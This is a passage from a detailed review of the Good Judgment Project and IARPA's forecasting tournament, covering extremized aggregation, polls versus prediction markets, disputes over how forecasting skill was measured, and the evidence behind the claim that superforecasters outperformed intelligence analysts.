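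Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give another, purely statistical reason why average forecasts are too moderate. When the right answer is 90 percent, a forecaster can be at most 10 points too high but as much as 90 points too low, so random errors pull the average toward the middle. The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't combine separate pieces of evidence. Satopää (2014) infers that forecasters probably differ because they know different things, and not just because of random error, since crowds do better when their combined forecast can go beyond the range of individual forecasts.

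The best value of a therefore depends on how much information the forecasters share, which varies from question to question. Ungar and colleagues doubted that their value was best for every problem. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the method adds another number for researchers to choose. The plain median of individual forecasts, which has no such number, came a close second in the project's tests. Shared information may also explain why the superforecasters' simple median did about as well as the project's best formula, since forecasts need less extremizing when people have already told each other what they know.

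### Prediction polls and prediction markets

Whether prediction markets beat polls depends on how the poll answers are combined. In the first year, Ungar and colleagues found that markets did better than a plain average of team members' forecasts. The teams did better than the markets once the researchers weighted the forecasts, discounted old ones and extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%).

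*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) confirmed this. The project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls, and they forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls, but team polls with the full statistical treatment were more accurate than market prices. The polls' advantage was largest early in long questions.

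This compares two complete systems, since a tuned formula was applied to the polls but not to the market price. It also doesn't mean that one system should replace the other. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining people's stated beliefs with market prices gave significantly better forecasts than prices alone, so the prices did not fully reflect what the traders knew.

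### Skill, or choosing questions and timing?

The project let its volunteers choose which questions to answer and when. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Hauenstein and colleagues argue that this freedom distorted the results. They reanalyzed data from the first two years with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their answers. Once they controlled for outside factors such as question choice and timing, the effects of teams and training on estimated ability shrank, largely vanished or, in some cases, reversed.

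The second-year scores show why timing could matter so much. Untrained people working alone averaged 0.39 in the middle of a question and 0.26 in its last week. Chang and colleagues describe a scoring method that averaged over the days when a person had a forecast in place, so someone who waited until the last week would look a third better than an equally skilled person who started in the middle. That difference is larger than the gap between trained teams and untrained individuals. Murmann and Beisemann similarly complain that the Brier scores used to pick superforecasters don't account for when forecasts were made.

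Random assignment doesn't resolve this objection. It shows that training and teamwork improved people's scores, but part of the improvement may have come from changes in which questions people answered and when. In the first year, trained people and team members attempted fewer questions than others. The third-year course included the advice to "select the right questions to answer", though Hauenstein and colleagues' reanalysis stops before that year.

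Mellers and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and standardized scores within each question, comparing each person with everyone else who answered it. A score of 0.05 on an easy question earns little credit if most people scored close to that, while 0.40 on a hard question can count as excellent. Standardizing removes most of the reward for picking easy questions but not the reward for answering late, so they also ran regressions that controlled for the date of a person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Training and teamwork still had clear benefits in both years. Teams also beat individuals in every period in the table, although those scores are not standardized.

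The two sides disagree partly about what counts as ability. In her reply in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers says that choosing questions and timing forecasts are "not bugs but features or skills" that accurate forecasters need. Her argument is strongest for updating. If a teammate posts a news story and the others revise their forecasts that day, the team has made them better forecasters, and a model that subtracts the effect of timing could subtract this benefit too. Her argument is weaker for skipping hard questions or waiting for the answer to become obvious, because IARPA scored the project on every question, every day. Project members had studied the issue earlier. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues asked whether good and bad forecasters choose questions differently.

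Hauenstein and colleagues also found that traits associated with "strategic responding" distinguished superforecasters from other people, which makes their success hard to explain. But strategy alone is an unlikely explanation. Superforecasters answered an average of 95 questions in a year when 114 were scored, so they had little room to avoid the hard ones. They were also far ahead in the first week, when nobody could gain by waiting, scoring 0.25 against 0.38 or worse for everyone else.

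Mellers has proposed an experiment with her critics in which everyone would forecast every question within the same period. The researchers would again vary training and teamwork. If the benefits remained, question choice and timing could not be the cause. The Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania lists the project as a funded proposal, but no results appear to have come out by December 2026.

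## Did the project beat intelligence analysts?

Nobody appears to have published a test of the best-known claim about the tournament, that superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. The project's experiments compared its volunteers with one another. The study that people cite for the claim compared the project's best formula with a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies.

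### Where the 30 percent came from

David Ignatius made the claim public on 1 November 2013 in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*. He was writing about the National Security Agency's mass surveillance and wanted to show that more secret data doesn't always lead to better judgment. Citing "a participant in the project", he wrote that the top forecasters did about 30 percent better than "the average for intelligence community analysts" with access to intercepts. He did not say how many questions the comparison covered or how they were scored, and he did not mention a prediction market.

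Someone leaked the result to Ignatius and the agencies never denied it, according to Christian Ruhl's comment on Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), a review for the research consultancy Arb. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that he could discuss the result only because Ignatius had published it. He described it as a win over a prediction market of professional analysts, by "25 or 30 percent". If he was right, the "average" in Ignatius's column was a market price, which would make the result more impressive because a crowd's combined forecast usually beats its average member.

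Later writers cite a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and three colleagues. The paper covers questions from August 2013 to May 2014, so Ignatius cannot have relied on its full results. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler note that fewer than 20 percent of its 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. That is at most 27 questions, too few for a 30 percent lead to mean much. They wonder whether he saw results from the second year instead, but they don't know.

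The project's leaders then repeated the claim. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) cited Ignatius when they wrote that a $5 million-a-year tournament had reportedly out-forecast an intelligence community with a budget of well over $5 billion. Ignatius's source may have been a member of their own team. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) wrote in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that Goldstein's study had found superforecasters about 30 percent better than analysts, but the study had not tested that comparison. The company Good Judgment claimed that superforecasters were "over 30% more accurate" in *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021).

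Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) were more careful in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, writing that the project beat the government's classified prediction market by 25 to 30 percent. But they took the figure from Tetlock's talk, so their paper adds no independent evidence.

### What Goldstein's study compared

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), which opened on the agencies' classified network in 2010, represented the analysts in the comparison. Traders used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Accounts differ on who could join. Ciocca and colleagues say the market was voluntary and open to government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance, which would include many people who are not analysts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, says only US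 government intelligence analysts could use it.

Trading on the market was thin. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) puts the market's lifetime total at about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, or about 19,000 forecasts a year over ten years. The 60 superforecasters in the tournament's second year made roughly 44,000 forecasts that year, based on their average of 95 questions each and 7.8 forecasts per question.

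The other side of the comparison was a method called All Surveys Logit. It combined the latest forecasts from a selection of people in the project's prediction polls, giving more weight to those with better records, more expertise and better results on psychological tests. It then extremized the combined forecast, moving it closer to 0% or 100%. The polls included thousands of ordinary forecasters and a few dozen superforecasters. None of the methods in the study appears to have used superforecasters alone, and Good Judgment Inc. confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that there was no superforecaster-only pool.

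On a scale where 0 is perfect, the ICPM scored about 0.23 and All Surveys Logit about 0.15, a 34.7 percent improvement. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the ICPM, and the plain average of its forecasters' predictions did notably worse.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the ICPM with All Surveys Logit, which they chose after seeing that it was the most accurate of about twenty methods. Choosing a method this way exaggerates its lead. They pointed out that several other methods came within 2 percent of it. A method 2 percent worse would still have beaten the ICPM by about 33 percent, so luck in the choice of method probably explains little of the gap.

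The scoring may also have helped the polls a little. The tournament's scoring rule encouraged forecasters to exaggerate on questions that could close early. The project judged its poll forecasters by that rule, while traders in both markets earned points under a different one.

The study never appeared in a journal, as far as Leech and Yagudin could find, and the 2015 draft seems to be the latest in circulation. Ruhl says it belongs to a case study by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, and that much of the data on the ICPM is classified. Even Good Judgment Inc. doesn't know which 139 of the third year's 161 questions the agencies posted on their market.

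### Better forecasters or a better formula?

Leech and Yagudin think that much of the project's 34.7 percent advantage came from its formula. The project's volunteers did about as well as cleared staff when each group traded in its own market. The project did a third better when it polled its volunteers and applied its formula. If the agencies had polled their analysts and applied the same formula, their forecasts would probably have improved too, narrowing the gap. Leech and Yagudin were 85 percent confident in their reading of the study.

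They also looked for studies that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts. They found only one, an unpublished extension of work by Sell and colleagues, in which the forecasters' advantage was about 3 percent.

Their argument assumes, not quite correctly, that the project's polls and its market drew on much the same people. The superforecasters took part in the polls and did not have a market of their own until the following year, so the polls probably beat the project's market partly because they had better forecasters. The comparison with the ICPM has the same problem, because a formula that can give extra weight to dozens of proven forecasters is partly a way of choosing people.

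In their reply for Good Judgment Inc., Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no data show whether any superforecaster was more accurate than any analyst, and that imprecise wording on the company's website added to the confusion. But they stand by the 34.7 percent figure as a comparison of the project's best methods with the ICPM.

An indirect comparison suggests that a superforecaster market might have beaten the ICPM, the intelligence community's prediction market. In the tournament's fourth year, the superforecasters' market did not differ significantly in accuracy from All Surveys Logit, the formula that had beaten the ICPM the year before. This is weak evidence, because the two comparisons used different questions and the superforecasters' market may have been less accurate than the formula by an amount too small to detect. Still, it suggests that a market need not be less accurate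 than a good formula if the right people trade in it.

Several other explanations remain untested:

- The project paid its volunteers a small flat sum, which may have kept them forecasting. According to a commenter on Leech and Yagudin's post, Goldstein and colleagues raised this possibility themselves.
- People tend to trust information more when it is secret. An analyst who gives an intercepted phone call too much weight could do worse than someone who has only read the newspapers. Tetlock also told Ignatius that too much information can overwhelm analysts.
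- Analysts specialize, but the questions covered the whole world. Ruhl asks whether the ICPM measured expert opinion at all, or "an expert on politics in the Horn of Africa" guessing the price of the ruble. Traders chose their own questions, so they may have stuck to what they knew, or they may have treated the market as a break from it.

The choice of questions may also have made classified information less useful. ACE needed questions that volunteers without clearances could research and that could be resolved using public sources. Analysts' access to classified information would probably help more with a question about the state of a hidden weapons program.

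The study does suggest that volunteers using public information forecast about as accurately as a prediction market of people with security clearances, and much more accurately when a good formula combined the volunteers' forecasts.

### The ICPM against written reports

Most analysts write reports rather than trade in prediction markets. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, tested the ICPM against 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014. Each report gave the agreed view of experts from several agencies. Stastny and Lehner turned statements in the reports into 99 questions for the market.

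An invented report illustrates the difficulty. In it, analysts have "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence, and "cannot rule out" that one group will confront another's militia. The question for the market might be whether fighting between the groups would kill at least 100 people within a week before 1 January 2014. The report contains no probability for that, so five experienced analysts read the real reports and estimated the probability each one implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

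The market's forecasts gave an average probability of 70 percent to what happened, compared with 58 percent for the reports as these readers understood them. The market also had newer information, because its questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was smallest where the delay was longest, and one would expect the opposite if newer information explained the lead. When the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, the reports' average rose only to 61 percent.

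However, of the 15 events that the ICPM rated around 70 percent likely, only four happened. The reports did about as badly, with eight out of 24. Stastny and Lehner suspect that the questions were unusually hard.

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, objected that the readers had mostly reported their own opinions. They had to give a personal forecast on each question just before estimating what the report implied, and he doubted that anyone could easily set aside an opinion they had just given. The two sets of probabilities correlated at 0.52, and the readers who made the best personal forecasts also derived the most accurate probabilities from the reports. He added that the readers' personal forecasts, made alone, were as good as the market's.

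| Forecast | Average error, Stastny and Lehner | Brier score, Mandel |
|---|---|---|
| ICPM | 0.302 | 0.188 |
| Readers' own, before reading the report | 0.371 | 0.194 |
| What the report implied | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| What the report implied, given recent events | 0.394 | 0.238 |
| Readers' own, after reading the report | Not given | 0.150 |

Whether the market and the readers tied depends on the measure. The market was clearly ahead of the readers' first forecasts by average error, the average gap between the probability and the outcome, but not by Brier score. The Brier score is the better guide here because average error rewards people for rounding everything to 0 or 100 percent.

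Stastny and Lehner replied that two forecasts of the same events will be correlated even if neither influences the other. Someone who guesses Toronto's temperature for each month and then copies the figures from a weather website will produce two similar lists, because both are higher in summer. A fairer test compares each reader's personal forecasts with the other readers' estimates of what the reports implied, since a reader's own bias can't affect those estimates. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when the forecasts and estimates came from the same reader. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that two lists have in common, so bias accounts for roughly 0.43² − 0.26², or about 12 percent, of the variation.

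They also denied that a report implies a single correct probability. If the analysts wrote "fair chance", they may have meant nothing more exact, and a policymaker has to interpret the phrase just as the five readers did. On this view, the study measured how accurate the reports were as people understood them.

This answers most of the charge of bias, but it doesn't explain why individual analysts working alone could match a market with several hundred regular traders. The reports were still useful, though their facts and reasoning seem to have been more useful than their predictions. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the forecast the report implied, and the reader's new forecast was better in 32 of them.

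The project beat the ICPM in one study and the ICPM beat the reports in the other, so the project might well have beaten the reports by an even larger margin. But the studies used different questions, and nobody gave the project's forecasters the 99 questions from the reports.

### The Canadian analysts

Better evidence for the analysts comes from Canada. Mandel and Alan Barnes studied forecasts in Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found them surprisingly accurate. In their 2014 commentary on that work, Tetlock and Mellers wrote that the project's best teams had Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar periods. If the questions had been equally hard, this would count against the idea that the best amateurs easily beat professionals.

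The questions were probably not equally hard. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had nearly perfect scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many answers were close to obvious. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, instead of in St. Louis. The Canadian researchers had experts rate the questions' difficulty, but only after the outcomes were known, when surprising results tend to seem more predictable.

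The scales may have differed too. A correct forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 only on the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. The same forecast would score 0.02 on the tournament's version. Tetlock and Mellers don't mention converting between them. If they compared the raw numbers, the project's teams had about half the error that the comparison implies.

A larger follow-up by Mandel and Barnes (2017), *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts from intelligence reports. They could translate the wording of 2,013 forecasts into numbers. These forecasts showed very good calibration and discrimination (separating events that happened from events that didn't), but they were underconfident, with probabilities too close to 50 percent. Extremizing corrects underconfidence, which supports Leech and Yagudin's guess that the project's methods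 would also have improved analysts' forecasts.

### The test that IARPA planned

IARPA had planned to test the methods on real analysts in the tournament's fourth year, but it is unclear whether it did. Samotin and colleagues do not mention such a test in their history of ACE. In 2019, Mandel was still urging intelligence agencies to run field tests of ACE's most promising methods, with traditional analysis as the baseline. If IARPA did run its test, the results were probably not public by then.

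Mandel described how such a trial could work. Analysts would answer a set of questions in their usual way, alone or in small teams, while the ICPM's traders answered the same ones. Some analysts would use the agencies' seven approved phrases for probability, and others would use numbers from the start. Researchers could then measure how much the approved phrases reduce accuracy, without asking outsiders to guess what a report meant. Adding a group whose stated probabilities went through the project's formula would test Leech and Yagudin's explanation directly.

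The agencies adopted a small part of the project's work. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals and learned that the project's training course had circulated among analysts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use prediction polls in finished intelligence reports. One estimated that analysts had cited the ICPM in only 10 to 20 reports over its lifetime. The National Intelligence Council handed the ICPM back to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent system was not its job, and the funding ran out in 2020.
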